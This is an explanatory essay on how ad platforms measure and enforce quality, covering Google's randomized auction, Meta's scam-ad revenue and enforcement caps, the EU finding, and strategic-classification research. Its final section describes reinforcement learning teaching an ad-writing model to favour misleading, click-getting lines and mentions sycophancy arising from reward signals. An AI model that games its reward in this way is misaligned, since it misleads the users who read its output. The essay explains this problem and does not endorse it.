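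Meta says that advertisers who tried the setting got 46% more conversions caused by their ads than with their usual campaigns. MediaPost's *Meta Introduces New Ad Performance Tools To Optimize Conversions* attributes this figure to Meta's internal tests. Haus, a company that sells advertising experiments, has independently compared the new setting with the standard one. It measured each setting's return per dollar using randomized holdouts or matched comparison groups, not the numbers Meta reports. Haus' *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026) gives the new setting's return as a multiple of the standard setting's.

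| Advertisers | July 2024 – June 2025 | July 2025 – June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 1.26 |
| Selling only directly to consumers | 0.94 | 1.38 |
| Also selling through other channels | 0.76 | 1.02 |

In the first year, advertisers who aimed for caused sales typically got less for their money than those who aimed for credited ones, although the 80% interval of 0.58 to 1.10 includes the opposite result. In the second year they got 26% more, with an interval of 1.11 to 1.43. Haus doesn't say how many tests these averages include, and it says part of the improvement came from a change in who ran the tests, since more of the recent ones came from brands that only sell directly. The advantage is also concentrated in those brands, probably because Meta can learn about purchases on a brand's own website much more easily than about purchases in somebody else's shop.

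Google's recent changes have mainly made measurement cheaper. Google's *Strengthen media measurement and ROI clarity with incrementality testing improvements* (2025) says that an experiment that might once have cost more than $100,000 can now cost $5,000, and that results are conclusive up to 50% more often. In 2026 Google also made GeoX generally available. This free software compares regions with and without ads and works with any advertising platform, so advertisers can use it to check Google's figures as well as Meta's.

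A $5,000 test can't provide as much information as a $100,000 one. At the 14 cents per person of Lewis and Rao's typical campaign, it would reach about 36,000 people. With a holdout group of the same size, the margin of error would be about $1.10 of sales per person, three times the effect needed for a 25% return. Counting conversions instead of dollars reduces the noise, and so does spending more on each person. Google makes up for much of the remaining shortfall in data with Bayesian statistics, which combine the new data with what the analyst already believed. PPC Land's *Google cuts incrementality testing budget requirements to $5,000 minimum* (2025) quotes the phrase "prior assumptions" for these beliefs. If they come from similar campaigns, they can improve the estimate considerably. But with little new data, the result mostly reflects the assumptions, which here come from the company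 selling the ads. Google also plans to let advertisers choose how much confidence a result requires, and a lower standard means more results count as conclusive with the same data.

### How far the objective can move

Each step from clicks toward profit removes one way of gaming the objective but leaves less data to learn from. The table continues the hotel example and shows how many people must each see the ad once to measure each rate to within 10% of its value. It assumes, as in the holdout example, that the ad causes a tenth of the sales it gets credit for.

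| Objective | Events per 1,000 showings | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 20 | 19,000 |
| Credited sales | 1 | 384,000 |
| Caused sales | 0.1 | 73 million, and 73 million held out |

The last step, measuring the sales that ads caused, requires by far the most people, because the advertiser has to find a small difference between two groups in which most buyers would have bought anyway. Measuring the profit they caused would take even more people, since profit varies with the length of a booking, which can be one night or two weeks.

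A hotel can't run an experiment that size for each headline, but it can bid on credited sales day to day and use occasional, larger experiments to decide how much a credited sale is worth. If ads cause a tenth of credited sales, a credited booking that earns $40 justifies a bid of $4. Separate figures for different kinds of customers are more useful. In the earlier example, the ad caused 15 of the 25 sales to newcomers but only two of the 302 to regulars, so a credited sale is worth $24 among newcomers and about 26 cents among regulars. With those values, the bidding system no longer bids heavily for people who were going to book anyway, although it still learns only from ordinary sales reports.

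Meta's setting applies much the same idea across thousands of advertisers, which gives it far more experiments to learn from than any one hotel could run. But the relationship between credited and caused sales may change once bids depend on it. If credited sales to newcomers become valuable, a dishonest affiliate has a reason to make regular customers look like newcomers, for instance by clearing the cookies that identify them. An advertiser using either method therefore needs a permanent holdout group. Pooling the group's purchases over several months gives a usable estimate of the whole program's effect, even when there are too few sales to judge any single ad.

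## When enforcement cuts the platform's own revenue

An advertiser can use a holdout group to measure what its ads achieve, but users can't check how hard a platform tries to protect them. The platform earns money from the scam ads it lets through, and it also decides what counts as quality, how sure it must be before it bans an advertiser, and how much revenue it will give up. Court records on Google and leaked documents from Meta show how the two companies made these decisions when helping advertisers or users would have cost them money.

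### Google's randomized auction

In 2019 Google began adding randomness to some of its ad auctions. In the new version, called the randomized generalized second-price auction, Google occasionally swaps the scores of the top two ads, so the runner-up takes first place. Advertisers can't opt out, but swaps happen when the scores are close, so an advertiser can avoid them by bidding well above its nearest competitor.

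In the example from earlier sections, B bids $1.00 and pays $0.80 a click, the lowest bid that keeps it ahead of A. Suppose Google swaps the two ads in one auction out of five unless the leader's score is at least twice the runner-up's. B has to bid $1.60 to be sure of first place, and by the same pricing rule it pays $1.60, although A hasn't changed. The real auction raises an ad's chances in many small steps, and the average price increase was much smaller.

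The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that in Google's experiments before the launch, the price of a click on the top ad rose by 5.91% on computers and tablets and 4.85% on phones, excluding searches for a particular website. Google expected 40% to 50% of the increase, or 2% to 3%, to last once advertisers had responded. In February 2020 Google put the auction's "tuning point" at about 3.7. The court took this to mean that the top bidder had to bid 370% more than the runner-up to keep its place, but if 3.7 is the ratio between the two bids, the right figure is 270% more.

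Google's engineers had reasons besides revenue. Wang (2019), in *AQER Notes*, summarized an internal review of the plan that October. Random swaps would stop one ad from winning every time, which was also Google's public justification for squashing. They would affect the price of every ad, whereas advertisers could avoid Google's existing charges for additional links and text by dropping those extras. Showing ads outside their usual positions would also produce data that helps separate an ad's appeal from the effect of its position.

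The argument about data is sound. But Wortman and colleagues had proposed such swaps with prices held fixed, while Google's auction gives advertisers a reason to bid more. When a reviewer asked whether the swaps improved quality, an engineer replied that he hadn't seen them do so. In another internal document, Google described the new auction as a way to address the "major priority" of raising revenue where there was little competition. A platform that wanted only the data could swap ads on a small share of searches and leave prices alone.

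### Clicks as a defense in court

At the trial, Google argued that its prices had fallen after adjusting for ad quality. Its expert measured quality by the click-through rate, which had risen from 10% in 2011 to over 30% in 2021. The court accepted that more clicks might mean better results for advertisers, but found the evidence weak because people had also started shopping online more and searching on their phones. Google had spent those years designing its auction to favor ads that people click, so a higher rate was poor evidence that the ads had become more useful.

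Google also changed prices to meet financial targets. It aimed to increase revenue by about 20% a year, and in eight of the nine years from 2010 to 2018, growth was within about one percentage point of 21%. When Google feared missing a target, it could declare a "Code Yellow", which made revenue-raising launches the top priority. Staff tried to keep price increases within the range of ordinary weekly fluctuations. In one document, they worried that advertisers who knew about an experiment would "attempt to game us" and persuade Google to abandon it. Digiday reports that Jerry Dischler, the advertising executive who defended squashing, testified, "We tend not to tell advertisers about pricing changes." Google found that advertisers mostly blamed price changes on themselves, their competitors or the season.

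Google turns away some revenue. Google vice president Adam Juda testified that on a large majority of searches, Google has advertisers who want to appear but judges their ads too poor to show (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 16*, 2023). This is consistent with Google's earlier cuts to the number of ads on phones, and it costs Google money, at least in the short run. But a company can be strict about irrelevant ads and still adjust its auction to charge more for the relevant ones. Users who see bad ads may leave or stop clicking, while advertisers who can't tell why their prices rose have little reason to go elsewhere.

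### Meta's estimate of its scam revenue

Google's pricing changes mostly cost honest advertisers money, whereas Meta had to decide how much of its own income to give up by banning dishonest ones. The public knows about those decisions mainly from internal documents that Reuters reported on in late 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles, which include replies from Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone.

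In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. It estimated that ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year and that users saw 15 billion of them a day. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10.1% figure "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it included many legitimate ads. He said Meta later found the true number was lower, but he declined to give it. According to *Meta has a scam problem*, Meta told the newsletter Platformer that fraud makes up less than 10% of its revenue but gave no exact figure, so the share could be only slightly below 10%.

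Stone said Meta made the estimate to check its planned spending on enforcement. Executives aimed to reduce the share gradually, from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027, which would leave more than half of it after three years. In a 2025 document, Meta expressed concern that a sudden drop in this income could upset its business projections.

Meta also compared the income with the likely penalties. It expected fines of up to $1 billion, but every six months it earned $3.5 billion from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure. In a November 2024 document, staff wrote that this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators, and that leadership had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy.

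### When Meta bans an advertiser

Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud, and Meta bans only those rated at least 95% likely. Among 20 advertisers right at that threshold, one would be honest on average, so Meta treats the harm of banning one honest business as about equal to the benefit of banning 19 frauds. Among advertisers rated 80% likely to be committing fraud, Meta leaves four frauds in business for every honest advertiser it protects. Reuters quotes no reply from Meta about the threshold.

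A high threshold makes sense for fully automated decisions. Google also used one, but it could send doubtful cases to trained reviewers. Meta mainly responded to advertisers below the threshold by charging them more.

Advertisers that Meta had already caught could also keep running ads for a long time. A small advertiser had to be flagged for promoting financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and kept running. Reuters quotes no reply to this either. Account size may explain part of the gap, because an account that runs 60 times as many ads would collect about 60 times as many strikes at the same rate of violations. Blocking accounts based on the share of their ads that break the rules would allow for this. But Meta also kept advertisers whose share was very high. In 2024 it found that more than half the ads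 from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deception, and it responded by raising the company's prices. Meta says it later cut ties with Beijing Tengze, but not when.

In the first half of 2025, according to a February document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge told the team to be cautious because they had "specific revenue guardrails". Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

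Honest ads blocked by mistake counted toward the limit along with scams, which gave the team a reason to be accurate. But the limit also protected the biggest scammers most, because banning them used it up fastest. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month. Removing them would have used up the limit in two months, unless other advertisers quickly bought the space. Their removal gives some support to Stone's account.

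### What a higher price does to a scam

In 2024, Meta began charging suspected scammers more to win ad auctions, which should reduce both their profits and the number of people who see their ads. It described these "penalty bids" as a centerpiece of its work against scams.

The effect depends on how much the scam earns. Suppose Meta halves the scores of two suspected scammers, each bidding in a separate auction for a thousand showings that would bring 20 clicks. One is a shop that sends shoddy goods and takes an average of $1.50 from each visitor. The other is the fake investment site from an earlier section, which takes an average of $20. Both face the same honest competitors, a hotel with a score of $20 per thousand showings and a bookshop with a score of $16. With a single ad slot, Meta's pricing rule gives the same price as Google's.

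Without the penalty, both scams beat the hotel and pay $1.00 a click. With the penalty, they would have to pay $2.00. The scam shop can't afford that, so the hotel takes its place and pays $16 to stay ahead of the bookshop. The investment site pays the $2.00 and still keeps $18 from each click.

| Scam | Platform's income before | Platform's income with penalty | Users' losses before | Users' losses with penalty |
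|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoddy shop | $20 | $16 | $30 | $0 |
| Fake investment site | $20 | $40 | $400 | $400 |
| Total | $40 | $56 | $430 | $400 |

The penalty removes half of the scam showings but only 7% of the losses, while the platform earns 40% more. To drive out the investment site as well, Meta would have to cut the site's score by over 95%, which is close to a ban. The penalty also hurts honest businesses that Meta wrongly suspects. An honest shop that earns $1.50 a click would lose its place just as the dishonest one does, and honest businesses are less likely than investment scams to have the profits to absorb the higher price.

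Stone said that penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the months after their introduction showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. The fall in revenue is evidence in Meta's favor, because a company that was mainly collecting more money from scams would expect its revenue to rise. In the example, which uses invented numbers, the platform loses $4 when a scam leaves and gains $20 when one stays, so its income falls only if more than five leave for each one that stays. Reuters reports that the higher prices offset part of the lost revenue.

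The fall in scam reports is harder to interpret. Reports count people who noticed a scam, not how much money they lost, and a few victims of an investment fraud can lose more than hundreds of people who received bad handbags. The number of reports also depends on whether users think reporting is worth the trouble. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages. Platformer questions how much to celebrate a decline in reports when Meta has dismissed so many valid ones.

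Meta could keep the surcharge as a deterrent without profiting from it by putting the money into a fund for victims. The investment site would still pay $40, but Meta would keep only the $20 it would have received without the surcharge, so the surcharge would no longer make it more profitable to let the site stay.

### The crackdown on scams from China

China blocks Meta's services, but Chinese companies can still advertise on them to people abroad. These companies' ads brought Meta $18.4 billion in revenue in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It created an anti-fraud team for China, and in the second half of 2024 the share fell to 9%.

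Late that year Meta asked the team to pause its work, citing an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg). It then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on approving new Chinese ad agencies. By mid-2025 the banned share had climbed back to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary, and that Zuckerberg hadn't ordered it disbanded but had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including China.

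Meta could find and remove much of the banned advertising when it tried. It halved the share in months, using existing methods. The improvement didn't last without continued effort, though scammers' adaptation may account for some of the rebound. The newly approved agencies probably explain only a little of it. In late 2024 their ads were bringing in $240 million a year, half of it from ads that broke the rules, while the seven-point rebound equals about $1.3 billion of Meta's Chinese revenue. Meta also restored the freeze before the year ended.

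At 2024 revenue, a fall from 19% to 9% would cost Meta about $1.8 billion a year if other advertisers didn't replace the income. That is 1.1% of Meta's total revenue, about seven times the 0.15% allowance. In February 2025 managers gave up trying to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of ads from elsewhere, and aimed only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said Meta had wanted to concentrate on the most dangerous scams worldwide.

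In a smaller case that May, staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month, mostly through agencies with special protection against automatic removal. When somebody asked whether Meta would punish those agencies, a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high." The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million a month, and first wanted to confirm that the ad growth staff wouldn't object. Stone said that these figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

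### Cleaning up the searches that regulators run

Regulators in Japan checked Meta's progress against scams by searching its Ad Library, a published database of the ads on its platforms, for keywords and celebrities' names. In 2024, Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser. Its staff identified the most common Ad Library searches in Japan, ran them repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent ads that appeared. Before long, they found fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days of that week.

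Meta's staff described the aim as making problematic ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone replied that there was nothing misleading about this, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Stone added that fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams on the platform.

Stone is right that every deletion helped somebody, but the deletions also made the number of scams in those searches a poor measure of the number elsewhere. This is an example of Goodhart's law, with the platform rather than an advertiser gaming the measure. If 10,000 scam ads are running in a country and the popular searches find 500 of them, deleting those 500 reduces the searchers' count to zero but the total by only 5%.

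Japan didn't impose the requirement, and Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" for other countries. The playbook recommended offering voluntary verification first, then asking for time to see whether it worked. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall regulation.

### The European Commission's finding

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. The Commission's investigation found millions of scam ads that were shown billions of times in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission considers that Meta failed to assess the risk properly and did too little to reduce it, even though Meta's first four annual risk reports had identified the problem. It also found that Meta lacked adequate measures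 against fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, and didn't give users good enough tools to report them.

Meta "firmly" rejected the finding, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). It said that in the past year it had removed 159 million ads and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams, and that it already uses advertiser verification. Like Google's removal counts, these figures don't show how many scams remain. The Commission's figures have a similar weakness, because its announcement reports billions of showings but not what share of all ads they were.

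Meta can now examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue. Meta's revenue in 2025 was over $200 billion, so the maximum fine is more than $12 billion, far above the $1 billion in fines that Meta had expected. The consumer group BEUC, which had given the Commission evidence and asked it to move faster, welcomed the finding in *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* (2026).

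### Separating enforcement from revenue

A government could reduce this conflict by having someone other than the platform measure the scams, making the platform pay for the harm they cause, or requiring it to verify advertisers even when that is unprofitable.

An independent auditor would need a random sample of the ads that users actually see, because a platform can clean up the ads shown for a particular list of searches. If the auditor sampled ads in proportion to their revenue, about 1,600 ads in each sample would be enough to confirm a fall from 10.1% to 7.3%. Checking Meta's planned improvement from 6% to 5.8% would take about 220,000 ads a year, so an auditor would do better to compare results over longer periods. Auditing auction changes would also be manageable. Google's Dischler testified that the company runs about a thousand experiments a year on the quality of search ads, of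 which about a fifth concern the auction and only some lead to launches.

The auditor would also need its own definition of a scam. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its policies. The rest, including ads for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". An auditor who applied Meta's policies would have cleared more than three-quarters of the examples.

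Liability gives the platform a financial reason to act on what the auditor finds. Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit there, and the company hurried to comply. In 2025 it paid only about $590,000 for four violations. The threat worked because the total fine rose with each ad, whereas Meta could simply budget for a single expected settlement.

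Too much liability for fraud would make platforms ban honest advertisers. Suppose an advertiser pays a platform $1,000 a month and, if it is fraudulent, takes $10,000 a month from users. A platform that had to repay all those losses would profit from banning any advertiser with more than a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Among the banned advertisers just above that threshold, nearly nine out of ten would be honest. A liability rule therefore needs a quick appeals process and a penalty for wrongful bans.

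Mandatory verification is easier to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a platform has identified an advertiser without judging the ad. The Commission lists it as a step Meta could take. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking those who stayed unverified could cost up to 4.8% of its revenue, or about $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. Stone said that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of Meta's revenue already comes from advertisers it considers verified. Verification does have limits, but the expected loss of revenue also helps explain why Meta didn't adopt it worldwide on its own.

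Verification should be the minimum, and an auditor should measure how many scam ads still get through. A government could then charge the platform for each percentage point of its revenue that the auditor traces to scams. One percent of Meta's 2024 revenue was about $1.6 billion, so the charge per point would have to exceed that before removing scams became more profitable than keeping them.

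## Choosing signals that are costly to fake

Even a platform with a strong incentive to enforce its rules needs signals that dishonest advertisers can't fake cheaply. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in school admissions, lending and hiring. Their results help explain why some of the platforms' countermeasures worked better than others.

### Who crosses a threshold

The number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school. But if schools admitted children on that basis, parents could buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game. The designer publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and each person changes their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the change costs. The designer anticipates this and picks the rule that is most accurate after people respond.

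This example is adapted from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020). A platform scores websites from 1 to 100, and those that score at least 50 deserve a good place. A good place is worth $30 to any site, and raising the score by a point without improving the site costs $10. A site will therefore raise its score by at most two points, because three would cost as much as the place is worth. The table assumes one site at each score.

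| Threshold | Undeserving sites accepted | Deserving sites rejected | What deserving sites would have to spend to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0 | $0 |
| 51 | 1 | 0 | $10 |
| 52 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| 53 | 0 | 1 | $60 |

At a threshold of 50, the sites that score 48 and 49 get in by inflating their scores. A threshold of 52 keeps them out and makes no mistakes, but the deserving sites at 50 and 51 now have to inflate their scores too. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call this expense the social burden in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, any rule more accurate than the plain threshold of 50 also has a higher burden. They note that creditworthy Americans open extra credit lines just to improve their scores. They recommend weighing the burden against accuracy, which would often mean a threshold between the two extremes.

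The example also assumes that everyone gains the same $30. Suppose a scammer whose site scores 30 expects to make $300 from a good place. The scammer will spend $220 to reach 52. Keeping the site out takes a threshold of 60, which also shuts out the eight deserving sites that score from 50 to 57. A platform that faces very profitable scams therefore can't rely on raising the threshold, and needs signals that are harder to fake.

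Hardt and colleagues tried this on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for local recommendations. They roughly estimated how much a spammer would lose by changing each of 15 features. Removing a link defeats the purpose of the message, and followers are hard to gain, but anyone can change the number of words. A classifier built around these estimates beat a standard one even with a small amount of gaming and partly wrong estimates. However, the researchers only calculated how spammers would respond, and real spammers may find tricks that the estimates leave out.

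The best rule can also be very hard to compute. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for simple models of how difficult signals are to fake, but proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a rule that no small change would improve is intractable in general, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard. A platform will usually have to settle for a reasonable rule and test it.

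### Signals that cost the dishonest more

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when a costly signal is informative. In one example, an employer can't tell workers who produce 2 from workers who produce 1. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 1/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

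Weaker workers skip the education if 2 − y* < 1, and stronger workers get it if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when the requirement y* is between 1 and 2. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 sorts the workers no better and costs each stronger worker another 0.4. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and the employer couldn't use education to tell them apart.

Both of Spence's groups gain equally from passing as strong, but a scam may gain far more than an honest advertiser. Suppose the hotel from earlier earns $2 a click, the fake investment site earns $20, and each expects 1,000 clicks. Both will buy a badge of quality that costs $1,500. To separate them, the badge must cost the hotel less than $2,000 and the scam more than $20,000, so charging the scam five times as much as the hotel wouldn't be enough. Meta's penalty bids have the same weakness.

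A deposit could come closer. Suppose the platform holds $25,000 for six months and keeps it if the advertiser turns out to be a fraud. At 5% interest, this costs the hotel about $625. If the platform catches nine in ten scammers before returning the money, a scammer would lose an average of $22,500. But many honest small businesses don't have $25,000 to spare. Identity verification is easier for them because an honest owner already has the documents.

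The deposit deters scams only because the platform checks for fraud. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds such checks to the theory. The expected cost of faking is the cost of making the fake plus the chance of detection times the penalty if caught. In the paper's example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or overstate their assets at a cost of 0.2, with a penalty of 2 if caught. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected cost of lying is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. If it detects 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

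At a detection rate of 20%, applicants do equally well by lying or earning the credential. Checking more than that deters nobody else in this example, but more honest applicants are wrongly accused. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti therefore recommend checking just enough to make faking unprofitable. Applicants respond the same way to a 20% chance of losing 2 and a 2% chance of losing 20, but a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks and severe penalties. Platforms are often in this position, because wrongly banning a small advertiser costs them little. Society would do better with more frequent checks and milder penalties.

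### Improvement and imitation

Some advertisers respond to a signal by making a better page, which is what the platform wants. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) examines when a rule can cause this response. In one example, a review site ranks restaurants by their reviews and number of visitors. A better restaurant does well on both measures, but an owner can also buy fake reviews or pay people to check in.

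Suppose $100 spent on better food adds 3 points to each measure, while $100 spent on either kind of fake adds 5 points to one of them. If the site ranks by reviews alone, fake reviews are the better buy. If it adds the two measures together, better food is, because it earns 6 points instead of 5. But if $100 of fakes added 7 points, the owner could spend $50 on each kind and gain 3.5 points on both measures, which is more than food adds however the site weights them. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, some weighted sum of the measures makes honest effort the best choice if and only if no mix of fakes beats it on the measures for the same money.

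Adding a signal helps most when the tricks that raise the existing signals don't raise the new one. For example, a platform might combine dwell time with a count of repeat searches.

The designer also needs to know why a signal correlates with quality. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines gaming as a response that changes the score but not the quality, and improvement as one that changes both. Its example is a software company that favors job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. This rule produces better applicants if contributing makes people better programmers, but only more contributions if good programmers just tend to contribute more. The company could see the same correlation in either case. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that lead to improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes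 what.

A signal that results from quality but doesn't affect it can still lead to better quality if that is the easiest way to improve the signal. For example, a bad page causes visitors to return quickly to the search page. An advertiser can reduce these returns by improving the page or by disabling the browser's back button. If the platform rejects pages that disable the button, improving the page may become the easier option.

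### When to reward a measure less

Even an accurate signal that is hard to fake can do harm by drawing effort away from something the platform can't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

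In a simple version of their model, a worker will put in 40 hours for a fixed wage and split them between two tasks as the employer asks. The employer can measure only one of the tasks, and the value of the result is the hours spent on one times the hours spent on the other. An even split gives 20 × 20 = 400. If the employer pays any bonus for the measured task, the worker spends all 40 hours on it and the result is worth nothing. The fixed wage is therefore better, even if the employer can measure that task perfectly.

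The conclusion is this extreme because the worker doesn't mind which task they do, and because the work is worthless if they neglect the unmeasured one. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that when tasks compete for a person's attention, the reward for one should be weaker the harder the others are to measure. If doing one task makes the other easier, a stronger reward for it can be right.

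An advertiser similarly divides its effort between making a headline attractive and making it accurate. The platform measures clicks well and accuracy poorly, which is a reason to give clicks less weight, as squashing does. A minimum standard can also limit the distortion. If every page that loads within three seconds passes, advertisers have no reason to strip out useful pictures to save another half second.

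But weaker rewards work only if people will do some of the unmeasured work anyway. A hotel that needs satisfied guests has a reason to do it, unlike a scammer. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the desired one. Similarly, a platform can ban fake countdowns, which requires less measurement than rewarding honesty.

### Hiding or randomizing the rule

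Advertisers can work out hidden rules by testing them. Hardt and colleagues write that secrecy "is not a robust solution". In Germany, volunteers collected people's data to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score. Kleinberg and Raghavan write that secrecy also favors insiders.

Secrecy can also make the designer's own decisions worse. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) call this effect the "price of opacity" in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. Suppose the platform in the first example uses a threshold of 52 but keeps it secret, and the websites guess 51. The site at 50 spends $10 to reach 51, the site at 51 does nothing, and both fail. The websites' one-point error makes the platform reject two deserving sites, because sites that respond to a threshold cluster right at its edge. In experiments with loan data, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy could do the most harm to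 people with few social connections, who had fewer other people's results to learn from.

Secrecy sometimes helps, though. If the real threshold is 50 and everyone believes it is 53, the sites at 48 and 49 don't bother to fake and the platform makes no mistakes. But the platform can't count on everyone overestimating the threshold. Even if it hides how it detects fakes, it should announce that it checks for them and what the penalty is, because sites won't be deterred by a check they don't expect.

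Randomness can also discourage faking. Braverman and Garg propose raising the chance of acceptance gradually, so that an extra point is never worth more than it costs. In the first example, the platform could accept a site that scores 49 one time in three, a site that scores 50 two times in three, and every site from 51 up. Each extra point then adds at most a one-third chance of winning $30, which is worth no more than the $10 the point costs, so no site gains by adding points. The platform averages two-thirds of a mistake, compared with none at a threshold of 52, but deserving sites spend nothing on inflating their scores.

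The platform would be tempted to abandon this rule because, once nobody is faking, it could avoid all mistakes by accepting every site that scores at least 50. If sites expect that, they will start faking again. Braverman and Garg suggest making the measurement noisier instead, because a platform that never gets the precise score can't abandon the rule in this way. Randomness also works poorly against the scam that stands to gain $300. To deter it, each point could add only a one-in-thirty chance of acceptance, so the platform would have to accept or reject many honest sites almost at random.

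### Vetting a proposed signal

Before a platform uses a signal in ranking, it should list everyone who can move that signal, including rivals who might want to lower a competitor's score. It should then find the price of the cheapest fake, by asking its own staff to produce one or checking what sellers of fake reviews and old accounts charge. It should compare that price with what the most profitable scam would gain, because an average advertiser's profits are a poor guide to what a scammer can afford.

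A trial can show whether raising the signal helps users. The platform tells a random group of advertisers that the signal now counts, applies the rule only to them, and has raters compare their pages with other advertisers' pages without knowing which are which. If the signal rises but the pages get no better, the advertisers are imitating quality. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) develops a related idea, in which a designer learns which features matter by watching what happens when people change them.

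The longer a fake goes undetected, the more the faker can earn. A scammer who makes $50 an hour recovers the cost of a $2,000 fake in 40 hours. That cost will deter the scammer if the platform usually discovers the fake within a day, but not if discovery takes a month.

The table applies these questions to four possible signals.

| Signal | Who can move it | Cheapest fake | Does moving it help users? | When a fake shows |
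|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | Advertiser | Padding the page, at almost no cost | Only if the page gets better | Within days, if users keep searching again |
| Loading speed | Advertiser | A fast page shown only to the platform's crawler | Yes, unless useful content disappears | On the first disguised visit |
| Sales the advertiser reports | Advertiser | Invented sales, at almost no cost | Only if the sales are real and buyers are satisfied | Perhaps never, without receipts |
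| Years without a confirmed complaint | Advertiser, or rivals with false complaints | Buying an old account | Yes, if complaints are easy to make | When the new owner's ads change |

A platform can safely reward loading speed if it measures it on users' own devices, because the easiest way to score well is then to make the page faster. Dwell time is better used to select pages for review, since padding a page takes little effort but is fairly easy to spot. Platforms should leave unverified sales reports out of the quality score, as Google does. A clean record is useful if the platform watches for sudden changes in an account's ads and investigates complaints before counting them. The platform should regularly recheck how hard each signal is to fake, because faking it may have become much easier since last year.

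## What happens when AI models are trained on clicks and approval

An advertiser that wants more clicks has to work out which headlines attract them. A company that trains an AI model on clicks automates that search, and the model may learn to write misleading headlines even if nobody at the company wants them.

A language model writes by calculating how likely each possible next word is and choosing among them. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model a prompt, has it write several responses and gives each one a score, called the reward signal. Software adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-scoring responses more likely. Suppose a model that advertises a bookshop writes "New novels from $8" nine times in ten and "You won't believe what just arrived" one time in ten. If the second line keeps scoring higher, training may reverse those proportions, and the model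 may start writing similar lines for hotels. The adjustment depends only on the score, so training reinforces a misleading line as readily as an informative one. Developers often combine several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

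### Meta's ad-writing model

Meta has a tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The tool's first model, released in November 2023, imitated selected ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta then trained a model to write ads that get more clicks.

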